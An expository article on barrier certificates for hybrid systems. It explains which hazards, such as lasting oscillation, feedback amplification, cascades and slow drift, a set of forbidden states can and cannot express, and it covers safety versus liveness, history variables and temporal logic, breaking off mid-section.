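# Hazards of whole trajectories that barrier certificates on states cannot express

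## What a barrier certificate proves, and four kinds of hazard

A barrier certificate is a function that proves, for a mathematical model of a system, that the system never enters a chosen set of forbidden states. Engineers want such proofs in air traffic control, autonomous vehicles and life support, where entering a forbidden state even once is unacceptable. The method goes back to *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004). A hybrid system, such as a room with a thermostat, combines continuous change with discrete switching. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) mentions a successful application to a NASA life support system with six operating modes and ten continuously varying quantities.

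A system can be hazardous even when engineers permit every state it passes through. It can oscillate without end, magnify small disturbances, pass a failure from one part to the next, or drift from its normal condition over months. How fully forbidden states can describe these hazards is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

### A heated room

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, model the temperature of a room in steps of five minutes. The air outside is at 15 °C and the heater at 55 °C. At each step the room moves 4% of the way towards the outside temperature and, with the heater valve fully open, 1.8% of the way towards the heater's. The room starts between 21 and 22 °C. Temperatures of 20 °C and below, or 23 °C and above, are off limits. Their model also contains random noise; without the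 noise, and with the valve half open, the rule for the next temperature is

$$x_{k+1} = 0.951\,x_k + 1.095.$$

The *state* of a system is the list of variables that a model uses to describe it at one moment. Here the only variable is the temperature, but a different model could also include the valve's position or the number of times it has moved since morning. A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states that the system passes through. From 21 °C the room goes to 21.07, then 21.13, and gradually approaches 22.35 °C, where the heat coming in balances the heat going out. The *reachable set* contains every state that some trajectory visits from some permitted start, which here means all temperatures from 21 °C up to, but not including, that resting point. An *invariant set* is a set that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. The range from 21 to 22.5 °C is invariant because, in one step,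 21 goes to 21.07, 22.5 goes to 22.49, and every temperature between 21 and 22.5 goes to a value between those two results.

### The three conditions

A barrier certificate assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state $x$. For systems that move in steps, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, state the conditions in this form:

- Start: $B(x) \le 0$ for every permitted starting state.
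- Separation: $B(x) > 0$ for every forbidden state.
- Step: if $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(x') \le 0$ for every state $x'$ that can follow $x$.

These conditions suffice, by induction on the number of steps. For any trajectory $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from a permitted start, the start condition gives $B(x_0) \le 0$. If $B(x_k) \le 0$ for some $k$, the step condition gives $B(x_{k+1}) \le 0$. So $B$ is at most 0 at every state of the trajectory, however long it runs. Every forbidden state has $B > 0$, so the trajectory never contains one.

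For the room, $B(x) = (x - 21)(x - 22.5)$ works as a barrier certificate. It is at most 0 exactly when $x$ is between 21 and 22.5 °C, a range that includes all the starting temperatures. It equals 2.5 at 20 °C and 1 at 23 °C, and it increases further out. The step condition restates that the range is invariant.

The certified range is slightly larger than the reachable set. As *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) points out, the states with $B \le 0$ over-approximate the reachable ones, so we don't have to compute the reachable set itself. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) states the general principle that any function works if it is at most 0 on all reachable states and positive on all unsafe ones. In general there is no effective way to check this directly, but we can check the step condition, which is stronger than the principle requires.

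For systems that move continuously, the step condition becomes a condition on the rate of change of $B$. The theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie requires only that this rate be at most 0 at the states where $B = 0$, which is too weak if read literally. Let $x$ move to the right at constant speed 1 and take $B(x) = x^3$. The rate of change of $B$ is then $3x^2$, which equals 0 at $x = 0$, the only state where $B = 0$. The condition holds, but the system still travels from $-1$, where $B$ is negative, to $1$, where it is positive. Prajna's thesis gives two sound versions, one requiring the rate of change to be at most 0 throughout the region under study and the other requiring it to be strictly negative wherever $B = 0$.

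Finding a suitable $B$ is usually the hard part. When polynomials describe the system and its sets, Prajna and Jadbabaie search for a polynomial $B$ by writing the required inequalities as sums of squares, which a standard type of convex optimisation can handle. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose certificates, then checked them with automated solvers and the proof assistant Lean. They verified 81 of 105 stability and safety problems this way. The proof is valid whenever $B$ satisfies the conditions, however $B$ was found.

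### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier certificate examines a system whose controller somebody has already chosen. A control barrier function helps to choose the commands. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set as the states where a function $h(x)$ is at least 0, and call $h$ a control barrier function if at every state some available command $u$ achieves

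$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The inequality limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set, and at the edge it forbids going further. Take $h = x - 20$ for the lower limit of the room and let $\alpha(h)$ be $h$ per hour. At 22 °C the temperature may fall by up to 2 degrees an hour, at 20.5 °C by half a degree an hour, and at 20 °C not at all. (The upper limit needs a function of its own.)

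A safety filter sits between an ordinary controller and the machine and changes the controller's command as little as possible. In the notation of *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), if $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command that the ordinary controller proposes, the filter solves at every moment

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

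with a positive constant $\alpha$ this time. If the proposed command already satisfies the constraint, it passes through unchanged. A heating programme that shuts the valve at night would run undisturbed while the room is warm, and the filter would open the valve just enough as the temperature neared 20 °C. The choice of $\alpha$ decides how early this happens. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, note that filters built directly on an invariant set typically intervene only at its boundary, and they use a barrier function to make the intervention adjustable. Filters also have side effects inside the safe set, among them the unwanted resting points and endless loops that *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) sets out to characterise.

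In the original convention, a certificate $B$ is at most 0 on the safe side, while $h$ is at least 0 there, so $B = -h$ converts one into the other. Cao and colleagues instead write $B$ for a barrier that is at least 0 on the starting states and negative on the unsafe ones. From here on, $B \le 0$ and $h \ge 0$ both mark the safe side.

### What the guarantee is worth

Within the model, the certificate's guarantee covers every trajectory from every permitted start, with no time limit and no need for simulation. Simulation cannot match this because a continuous state has infinitely many possible values, and Prajna observes that simulation alone may miss bad behaviour. The guarantee can also cover uncertainty. If the equations contain a disturbance with a known range, and the certificate's conditions hold for every value in that range, the proof holds however fast the disturbance varies within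 it.

The proof does not apply outside the range. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant despite disturbances, which is a weaker guarantee than the original. Random noise with no upper limit weakens the guarantee to a probability. For the noisy room, Jagtap and colleagues obtain a controller that keeps the temperature within its limits for 50 steps, a little over four hours, with probability at least 0.9766.

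Under stated assumptions, a barrier certificate guarantees for all time only that a system will not enter certain states. That is still about as strong as engineering guarantees get, so the limit is no reason to distrust certificates.

### Four hazards

**Lasting or growing oscillation.** Suppose a crude thermostat replaces the half-open valve in the noise-free room, with the valve fully open below 21.75 °C and fully closed from 21.75 °C upwards. Every temperature between 21 and 22.5 °C now leads to one between 21.37 and 22.20 °C, so the same function $B$ certifies this room too. But the temperature here swings between roughly 21.5 and 22.1 °C for ever, whereas with the half-open valve it settles. The valve changes position more than two hundred times a day until it wears out. This repetition is the hazard, since a single state, such as 21.8 °C with the valve closed, is unremarkable. A valid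 certificate does exclude a swing that keeps growing, because it must eventually leave the permitted band, but a swing that grows and then levels off inside the band can pass.

**Amplification through feedback.** Suppose a microphone stands in front of its own loudspeaker, and a fraction $r$ of the signal comes back on each pass round the loop. A steady sound of size 1 then builds up to $1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-r)$. This is 2 if half the signal returns, 10 if nine tenths return, and grows without limit if all of it does. A snapshot gives only the sound level at one moment. A level of 10 may come from a loud source in a hall with no feedback, or from a source a tenth as strong in a hall where feedback amplifies every sound tenfold. The two halls differ in how much the output would change if the input were slightly different, which is a comparison between runs. A limit on loudness can exclude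 the worst runs, but it does not express how strongly the loop amplifies its input.

In a **cascade**, the failure of one part puts a load on others that makes them fail in turn. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) models three neighbouring rooms, each with a heater, that a controller keeps between 17 and 21 °C while it is −1 °C outside. Heat passes between neighbouring rooms ten times as readily as between a room and the outdoors. Suppose each heater also had a cut-out that trips after too long at high power (the published model has none). If one heater trips, its room draws heat from the neighbouring rooms, whose heaters then work harder and trip sooner than they otherwise would. All three temperatures can stay within their limits for a while, so a snapshot of them shows nothing wrong. A snapshot that also lists which heaters are off still does not show that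 the first failure caused the second, because three unrelated faults would produce the same snapshot.

**Slowly drifting equilibrium.** In the single room with the half-open valve, limescale may gradually reduce the heat that the heater delivers. At full strength the room rests at 22.35 °C. When the heater has lost a fifth of its strength, the room rests at 21.1 °C. The function $B$ from above satisfies its conditions for every heater strength in that range, so the certificate correctly stays valid throughout the decline, since no forbidden temperature occurs. But the resting point has moved more than halfway to the lower limit of 20 °C, which it will reach when the heater has lost somewhat over a third of its strength. The room adjusts within hours and the limescale takes months, so the room looks settled at any given moment, and its current state doesn't show that the resting point used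 to be 22.35 °C and is still falling.

### Where the shortfall might lie

In each of these cases, a proof that the system never enters a forbidden state can be correct even though the hazard is present. The reason could lie in at least three places.

The limitation might lie in the certificates themselves, if some systems avoided all forbidden states but had no certificate to prove it. But in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Rantzer (2005) prove that, under two conditions, a continuous system is safe exactly when a certificate exists. The conditions are that the sets involved are closed and bounded, and that some function strictly decreases along the motion everywhere in the region under study. A resting point inside the region, like the room's 22.35 °C, violates the second condition, though they show that one can often remove a neighbourhood of the point and still apply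 the result. Even when a certificate exists, finding it may take more computation than anyone has available.

The problem might instead be the choice of state variables. A model whose only variable is temperature does not include the thermostat's wear. If we add a counter of valve movements to the state, we can forbid every state with more than ten thousand movements. It is not obvious how many hazards this approach can handle, or what the drawbacks are of adding variables for each new hazard.

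The last possibility is that the requirement is the wrong kind of property for a barrier certificate. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, where something bad never happens, from liveness properties, where something good eventually happens. "The room settles down" sounds more like a liveness property. The microphone raises a further difficulty because its hazard depends on what would have happened with a different input, which no single run can show.

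Mathematical proofs can establish which hazards a given kind of requirement can express for any system, but not whether cars, power grids, markets or groups of AI agents actually behave in these ways. Experiments and incident investigations can show how those systems behave, but they don't establish what a requirement can express, so the two kinds of evidence have to be weighed separately.

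## Mathematical proof: what a set of forbidden states can and cannot distinguish

Suppose an engineer forbids a set $U$ of states in a system whose reachable set is $R$. The system meets the requirement to avoid $U$ exactly when $R$ and $U have no state in common. The order in which the system visits the states of $R$, its speed and the number of visits make no difference. So two systems with the same reachable set either both meet the requirement or both fail it, whatever $U$ is. If one of them is hazardous and the other harmless, no choice of $U$ can exclude the hazardous one and admit the harmless one.

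This result follows directly from the definition of the reachable set. It does not depend on how one proves that a system avoids $U$, so a better certificate or a faster solver would not change it. The converse also holds. If two systems have different reachable sets, some state is in one set but not the other, and forbidding that state distinguishes the systems. Forbidden states can therefore distinguish two systems exactly when their reachable sets differ.

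### Two pairs of systems that no forbidden set separates

Take the circle of radius 1 in the plane, and let every point on it be a permitted starting point. In one system the point travels round the circle forever at constant speed, and in the other it stays where it starts. The reachable set of both systems is the whole circle. If the horizontal coordinate is the displacement of a bridge deck, the deck swings between $-1$ and $1$ in the first system and stays still in the second. The same certificate, $B = x^2 + y^2 - 1$, works for both systems because it equals 0 everywhere on the circle and its rate of change is 0 in each.

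Growth and decay can be just as hard to separate. Let a point circle the origin while its distance $r$ from the origin changes slowly, inside the ring $0.1 \le r \le 1$:

$$\dot\theta = 1, \qquad \dot r = \pm\tfrac{1}{10}\,(r-0.1)(1-r).$$

With the plus sign, a swing grows from size 0.2 to 0.9 in a little over seven turns, and with the minus sign it shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 in the same time. The radial speed is 0 at both edges, so neither system leaves the ring. If every point of the ring is a permitted start, each system's reachable set is the whole ring. Reversing time and taking the mirror image turns one system into the other, and a set of states contains no information about the direction of time.

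Restricting the starting states can allow a set of forbidden states to distinguish the growing spiral from the shrinking one. If the system may start only with $r$ between 0.2 and 0.3, the growing spiral comes arbitrarily close to 1 and the shrinking one never exceeds 0.3, so forbidding $r > 0.5$ separates them. Engineers who can restrict the starting states should use this method. But if gusts or operators can put the system anywhere in the ring, the whole ring has to count as starting states, and the method no longer works.

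Real systems seldom have exactly equal reachable sets, but the argument only requires the hazardous system's reachable set to lie inside the harmless system's. The hazardous system then passes every forbidden-state requirement that the harmless one passes. In the heated room, the half-open valve produces every temperature from 21 °C up to nearly 22.35 °C, while the crude thermostat, which switches the valve endlessly, keeps the temperature between 21 °C and about 22.1 °C. The room with the thermostat therefore avoids any set of temperatures that the room with the half-open valve avoids.

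### Safety and liveness

A *trace* is what an observer records of a trajectory, such as the temperature at each step, or only whether the valve is open. A *trace property* is a requirement that each trace meets or fails by itself. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties to divide up what one has to prove about a program. Lamport later said he was generalising two facts that Robert Floyd had proved about ordinary programs: a program can stop only with a correct answer (safety), and it does stop (liveness).

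Lamport's opening example has a producer, which puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ of them, and a consumer, which takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages always stays between 0 and $b$. Lamport proves it in much the same way as one proves a barrier certificate, using assertions that hold at the start and that every step of either process preserves. The proof does not rule out runs in which only the producer gets a turn. In such a run, the buffer fills up, the producer waits forever and the consumer receives nothing, but the count stays between 0 and $b$. To prove any liveness property, Lamport has to add an assumption that excludes these runs.

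In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) make the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.

- $P$ is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning which no continuation can repair.
- $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies $P$.

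Avoiding a set of forbidden states is a safety property, because once a trajectory enters a forbidden state, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But the class of safety properties is wider. Alpern and Schneider include the rule that a service handles requests in order of arrival. Serving a request while an earlier one still waits breaks this rule, and we can't detect that by looking only at who is being served at a given moment.

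Their main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every sequence except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Then a sequence is in both $\bar P$ and $L$ exactly when it is in $P$. To show that $L$ is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning $\alpha$ had no continuation in $L$. Then every continuation of $\alpha$ would be in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Removing these continuations from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, with $\alpha$ as one more bad beginning. This contradicts the definition of $\bar P$ as the smallest.

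The theorem doesn't show that the safety part accounts for most of a property's content. Alpern and Schneider also prove that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties.

"The swing never goes on for ever" can be read as requiring that the displacement cross zero only finitely often. No finite record violates this requirement, because however many crossings the record contains, the swing could still stop straight after it. The requirement is therefore a liveness property, and more narrowly a *persistence* property, meaning that a trajectory visits some region (here, the crossings) only finitely often. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier's *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques* describes a finer classification that separates persistence from response, the requirement that something good happens again and again. The crude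 thermostat satisfies response because the room keeps returning to a comfortable temperature of about 21.8 °C, but it fails persistence because the valve never stops switching.

The similar requirement that the displacement never cross zero more than five times in a minute is a safety property. The sixth crossing within a minute violates it whatever happens later, so an alarm on the bridge could report the violation at once. Yet no set of forbidden positions can express this requirement. Suppose one point goes round the unit circle once a minute and another goes round four times a minute. The first point's displacement crosses zero twice a minute, which is allowed, and the second's crosses it eight times, which is not. Both points have the same reachable set, so any set of forbidden positions that rules out the second also rules out the first.

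### Adding memory to the state

A strong defense of forbidden states is that they fail to separate the pairs above only because the state has too few variables, and that adding variables that record the past, like the counter of valve movements, would separate them. For the crossing rule, one can store the time since each of the last six crossings and forbid every state in which the oldest of the six occurred less than a minute ago.

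A growing oscillation needs only one extra variable. Let $x$ be the displacement, $v$ its velocity and $m$ the height of the last peak. At the top of each swing the velocity is 0, and the recorder compares the new peak with the stored one. The forbidden set is

$$\{(x,v,m) : v = 0 \ \text{and}\ x > 1.05\,m\}.$$

If the new peak is no more than 5% higher than the last, the recorder replaces $m$ with $x$ and the motion continues. The recorder starts blank and stores the first peak.

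In the ring, a growing spiral whose first peak is 0.20 reaches about 0.26 one turn later, well above the permitted 0.21. Each peak of a shrinking spiral is lower than the one before, so it never enters the forbidden set. The equal-reachable-set argument still applies, but the two systems that could not be told apart before now have different reachable sets in the larger state, since only the growing system ever combines a stored peak of 0.20 with a new peak of 0.26.

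The threshold needs care because a swing that grows by 4% each time passes the test but doubles in 18 peaks. Storing the lowest peak so far and forbidding any peak above twice that value would catch this growth. After a swing has almost died out, a harmless nudge can produce a peak ten times the last one, so the rule also needs a minimum size below which it ignores peaks. These are not fundamental obstacles, but someone has to decide what counts as growth before defining the forbidden set.

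Adding memory in this way is an old and accepted technique. Lamport's 1977 proof uses two "fictitious variables" to count the messages sent and received, although the program itself does not need them. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport use the term *history variable* for an added variable that only records past actions and leaves the system's visible behaviour unchanged. One of their examples is a device that alternately displays 0 and 1. It behaves exactly like a clock that shows only its last binary digit. The full clock reading cannot be worked out from that digit, but it can be recovered by adding a history variable that counts the changes.

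For systems that move in steps, history variables can turn every safety property into a forbidden-state requirement. The variables store the whole trace so far, and the forbidden states are those whose stored trace is a bad beginning. By the definition of a safety property, a run violates the property exactly when it reaches one of these states. Storing much less is often enough, as with the single number $m$.

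Even if the state includes a complete log of everything observed so far, a set of forbidden states cannot express every liveness property. Suppose one device draws a whole number $N$ when it starts, with no upper limit, flips a switch once a minute $N$ times and then stops. A second device does the same but has one more possible setting, in which it flips the switch for ever. An observer who sees only the switch can keep a complete log, but both devices can produce exactly the same finite logs. If the log is the state, the two reachable sets are equal, so no forbidden set of logs separates the device that always stops from the one that may not. Abadi and Lamport prove a general fact behind this example. The runs of a state machine always form a safety property if they include every variable, even when there are infinitely many states, but the visible part of those runs need not form one.

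Engineers often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "The valve stops switching within an hour" is a safety property, and adding a clock to the state turns it into a forbidden set. This changes the requirement, since it rejects a room whose valve stops switching after 61 minutes, but few people would object to that. More seriously, each memory variable enlarges the space in which one has to find a certificate, and somebody must anticipate the hazard to know what to store. Memory of a single run doesn't help with amplification, which needs a requirement that compares runs, called a hyperproperty.

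### Turning liveness into safety

For finite systems, another use of memory removes the need for a deadline. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) aims to check liveness requirements of the form "$p$ eventually holds" using existing tools that could only search for reachable bad states. In a finite system, any run that goes on for ever must return to a state it has already visited. So if some run avoids $p$ for ever, there is also a run that goes from a starting state into a loop, avoids $p$ throughout, and can repeat the loop endlessly.

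Their translation adds two pieces of memory to the system. The first can save a copy of the current state once, at any moment. The second is a flag that records whether $p$ has held so far. The forbidden states are those in which the current state equals the saved copy and the flag is still off. The search for a reachable forbidden state covers every possible moment of saving, so it finds a loop without $p$ if there is one.

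Their small example is a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, with an unreachable fifth state, $-1$. The requirement is that the counter eventually reaches $-1$. The search can save state 0 at the start and return to it four steps later with the flag still off, which disproves the requirement. Their construction turns a system with $n$ states into one with $2n(n+1)$ states, so these five states become 60. They also describe a simpler but, in their view, extremely inefficient version that counts steps up to the number of states and then checks the flag.

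The method extends to persistence properties, such as a valve eventually ceasing to switch. Here the flag must record whether the valve has switched since the state was saved, and a state is forbidden if the system has returned to the saved state with the flag on. The system can repeat such a loop forever, and if it has finitely many states, endless switching always produces one.

With infinitely many states, the step "some state must repeat" fails. The growing spiral in the ring crosses zero twice per turn forever, but its radius keeps increasing, so it never returns to the same point. The search would find no loop and wrongly report that the crossings stop. Dividing the ring into small cells doesn't by itself fix this. The trajectory must then return to some cell, but a slowly dying swing can also pass through the same cell twice before it calms down, so a repeated cell doesn't prove that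 the crossings continue forever. The proof in Biere and colleagues relies explicitly on the finite number of states, and *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005) treats infinite systems separately. For continuous quantities such as temperature, closure certificates, which assign numbers to pairs of states, offer another way to prove persistence.

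### Forbidding the states that lead to a hazard

A second possible reply is to forbid the set $H$ of all states that lead to the hazard. This requires no memory, because in a known deterministic system the current state determines the entire future, so each state either leads to the hazard or doesn't.

Sometimes this works very well. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it is doing 20 m/s and the wall is 10 metres away, it hasn't yet hit anything, but the collision is certain. Forbidding all such combinations of speed and distance is a standard way of building a safe set. An oscillation can have an equally clear boundary. Suppose a controller produces

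$$\dot\theta = 1, \qquad \dot r = r\,(r-0.5)(1-r).$$

Swings smaller than 0.5 die away, a swing of exactly 0.5 keeps its size, and larger swings approach a permanent swing of size 1. So $H$ is the set where $r \ge 0.5$. If the system starts with $r$ at most 0.4, the function $B = r - 0.45$ proves that it never enters $H$. This ordinary barrier certificate therefore proves a liveness property, namely that the oscillation dies out.

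For a single known deterministic system, any requirement on the future of a trajectory is equivalent to a requirement on its starting state. This is consistent with the equal-reachable-set argument, which is about one fixed forbidden set applied to different systems, whereas $H$ is different for each system. $H$ is the whole circle for the point that travels round the unit circle, and it is empty for the points at rest.

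That dependence is a serious drawback when the controller is what an engineer wants to design. Suppose a colleague retunes the controller above so that

$$\dot r = r\,(r-0.2)(0.4-r).$$

Now a swing that starts at 0.3 grows toward a permanent swing of size 0.4. It never dies away, but it also never enters the old forbidden set $r \ge 0.5$, so the old requirement misses the hazard. If the colleague instead installs a controller that damps every swing, the old requirement rejects a harmless start at 0.6. The requirement "the swing dies away" stays the same through all these changes, and it is a requirement on trajectories. A safety filter raises the same difficulty because it changes $H$ by changing the controller's commands.

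Writing $H$ down also requires knowing which starting states lead to endless oscillation, which was the original problem. Once $H$ is known, a certificate adds almost nothing for long-run hazards. Whether an oscillation eventually dies away doesn't depend on its first few minutes, so in a deterministic system a trajectory is in $H$ either at every moment or at none. The proof then only requires checking that no starting state is in $H$. In the example above, $H$ can be read directly from the formula, but most nonlinear systems have no known formula of this kind.

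With disturbances, the current state no longer determines the future trajectory. The natural replacement for $H$ is the set of states from which some disturbance could lead to the hazard. If a gust can start a lasting swing from any state, that set includes every state.

### Other functions of the state

Functions of the state can still prove some things about oscillation or convergence. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety rest on invariance and proofs of liveness on well-foundedness, meaning that some quantity cannot keep decreasing forever. A *ranking function* assigns each state a whole number, never below 0, that falls at every step until the goal is reached. If the number starts at 12, it can fall at most 12 times, so the system must reach the goal. For the device that flips its switch $N$ times, the number of flips remaining is a ranking function, and anyone who can read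 that number can prove that the device stops.

*Lyapunov functions* serve a similar purpose for continuous motion. A Lyapunov function typically has its lowest value at a resting point and never increases along the motion near it. If it decreases strictly everywhere else, the system converges to that point. The radius $r$ works similarly in the ring, with the inner circle in place of the resting point. It decreases along every shrinking spiral and increases along every growing one, so the condition "$r$ decreases strictly between the two edges" distinguishes the two systems without memory.

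Both $r$ and a barrier certificate are functions of the state, so the limit must come from the condition we impose on the function and the conclusion we draw from it. The barrier argument uses only the sign of $B$. In the stricter version, where $B$ may not increase anywhere in the region, $B$ may well contain information about convergence, but the conclusion "the system never enters $U$" does not include that information.

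### Whether a safe system always has a certificate

The converse theorems, which concern whether every safe system has a certificate, are easy to confuse with all this.

With finitely many states, a certificate exists whenever the system is safe. Prajna and Rantzer illustrate this with four states, where state 1 is the start and state 4 is forbidden. The system can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Their kind of certificate gives each state $i$ a value $B_i$, which may not increase along any move and must be larger at state 4 than at state 1. The moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 require $B_4 \le B_2 \le B_1$, so no certificate exists, and the path 1, 2, 4 is indeed unsafe. If the last move goes from 4 to 2 instead, the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 satisfy every condition. There is always either a certificate or an unsafe path because of linear programming duality, a theorem that pairs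 each optimisation problem with a mirror problem.

If $B$ can be any function, every safe system has a certificate, namely the function that is 0 on the reachable set and 1 everywhere else. Difficulties arise only when $B$ must be continuous or smooth. Engineers want a continuous or smooth $B$ because they can check its rate of change without computing trajectories.

For continuous motion, the strictly decreasing function that the theorem of Prajna and Rantzer requires rules out closed loops as well as resting points, since no function can keep decreasing all the way round a loop and return to its starting value. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, give a simple case that falls outside the theorem:

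$$\dot x_1 = -10x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1.$$

Every trajectory follows an ellipse forever, except the one that rests at the origin. A trajectory that starts within distance 1 of the origin never reaches $x_2 = 2$, and $B = x_1^2/10 + x_2^2 - 1$ certifies this because it is constant along each ellipse. The theorem does not guarantee that this purely oscillating system has a certificate, but it does have one.

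Other safe systems have no certificate of the usual kind. In *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, Maghenem and Sanfelice adapt an example from the older theory of Lyapunov functions. A point circles the origin at constant angular speed while

$$\dot r = \tfrac12\, r^2 \sin^2(1/r).$$

The radial speed is 0 whenever $1/r$ is a multiple of $\pi$, so the circles of radius $1/\pi$, $1/(2\pi)$, $1/(3\pi)$ and so on are closed loops that shrink towards the origin. Between neighbouring circles, the trajectories spiral outwards. The formula is not quite smooth at the origin, though they describe it as smooth. Replacing one factor $r$ by $e^{-1/r}$ makes it smooth and keeps the circles and spirals. The only permitted start is the origin, and every other point is forbidden. The system is safe because the origin is a resting point.

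Now suppose a continuous function $B$ of the state is at most 0 at the origin, positive everywhere else, and never increases along a trajectory. $B$ must be constant on each circle, since it cannot increase along the circle and must return to its starting value. Spirals that start arbitrarily close to one circle approach the next one out, so $B$ is at least as large on the inner circle as on the outer. If $B$ equals $b > 0$ on one circle, it is therefore at least $b$ on every circle inside it. These circles shrink to the origin, so by continuity $B$ is at least $b$ there, which contradicts the assumption that $B$ is at most 0 at the origin.

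This rules out a certificate that one can check by its rate of change. The function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has the right sign everywhere, but it increases along the spirals however close they are to the origin. The example also depends on forbidden states that touch the starting state. If the system may start anywhere with $r \le 0.1$, and only points with $r \ge 0.2$ are forbidden, the closed loop of radius $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$ lies between the two sets, and $B = r^2 - 1/(4\pi^2)$ is a valid certificate. Its rate of change is 0 on that loop. A rate of at most 0 where $B = 0$ was not enough for the function $x^3$, but it is sufficient when the slope of $B$ is not 0 there and the system's equations are reasonably regular, as they are here. Engineers usually leave a margin between the starting states and the forbidden ones, so the counterexample matters more for theory than for practice.

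Maghenem and Sanfelice restore the equivalence by letting the certificate depend on time. Their $B(t,x)$ is the smallest distance between the set of permitted starts and the trajectory traced backwards from $x$ for a time $t$. This distance is positive at a forbidden state of a safe system, because otherwise a permitted start would lead there. It cannot increase along a trajectory, because the minimum is taken over a longer stretch of the same past as time goes on. If the set of starts is closed and no trajectory runs off to infinity in finite time, then under mild conditions on the equations the system is safe exactly when a time-varying certificate exists. In the example, the value at radius 0.2 is 0.200 at time 0, about 0.164 at time 10 and about 0.160 at time 100, and it always stays above 0.159.

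Computing this function requires knowing the past of every state, so the theorem guarantees that a certificate exists but does not make it easier to find. No converse theorem would help distinguish the growing spirals from the shrinking ones, because both systems stay inside the ring.

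## Hazards visible in one trajectory: temporal logic and its certificates

Growing and shrinking spirals that fill the same ring pass through the same states in a different order, so a requirement that distinguishes them has to refer to order or time. Temporal logic is a notation for such requirements. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, are built from labels that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the valve is open", using "and", "not" and operators that refer to later steps. Murali and colleagues use "next" and "until" as the basic operators and derive "always" ($\mathsf G$) and "eventually" ($\mathsf F$) from them.

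Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, covers quantities that vary continuously. Its labels are inequalities such as $x > 5$, and its operators have time limits. For example, $\mathsf F_{[0,10]}\,p$ requires $p$ to hold at some moment in the next ten seconds.

### Four formulas

Let $x$ be the displacement of a bridge deck from its centre line, in centimetres.

- Always: $\mathsf G\,(|x| \le 5)$. The deck never moves more than 5 cm from the centre.
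- Eventually: $\mathsf F\,(|x| \le 1)$. At some moment the deck is within 1 cm of the centre.
- Recovery within ten seconds: $\mathsf G\,(|x| > 1 \Rightarrow \mathsf F_{[0,10]}\,|x| \le 1)$. Whenever the deck is more than 1 cm off centre, it comes back within 1 cm in the next ten seconds.
- Eventually always: $\mathsf F\,\mathsf G\,(|x| \le 1)$. From some moment on, the deck stays within 1 cm.

The "always" formula forbids a set of states, which is the kind of requirement barrier certificates prove. It rules out a swing that grows past 5 cm. The "eventually" formula rules out a deck that hangs to one side from the start and never returns. The recovery formula rules out any later displacement that lasts longer than ten seconds.

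Suppose the deck swings forever, 3 cm to each side, once every four seconds. It passes through the centre every two seconds, so it satisfies the first three formulas and violates only "eventually always". The recovery formula therefore does not exclude lasting oscillation. Replacing its last condition with $\mathsf G_{[0,20]}\,(|x| \le 1)$ fixes this, because the deck must then stay within 1 cm of the centre for twenty seconds in a row. A monitor can detect a violation of the repaired formula within thirty seconds of the disturbance, whereas no finite record can show a violation of "eventually always", because it is a liveness property.

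The 1 cm tolerance also matters, because a swing that halves every minute never comes exactly to rest and so would violate "eventually always $x = 0$".

STL can express parts of the other hazards. For a cascade, a formula can require that no heater trips within an hour of its neighbour. This rules out the sequence of failures, but also two unrelated faults that happen close together. For amplification, let $w$ be the strength of the wind. The formula $\mathsf G(|w| \le 1) \Rightarrow \mathsf G(|x| \le 5)$ limits the response in each run, but we need a logic that compares runs to express whether a slightly stronger wind would have caused a far larger swing. Drift away from a known value is easy to express, as in "the room always stays within half a degree of 22.35 °C". Drift relative to the room's own past is harder, for the same reason that growing peaks are.

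### Deadlines as moving barriers

Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, enforce some STL formulas by letting the barrier function depend on time. The controller must keep $h(x,t) \ge 0$, and the condition on its commands gains a term for the movement of the barrier itself:

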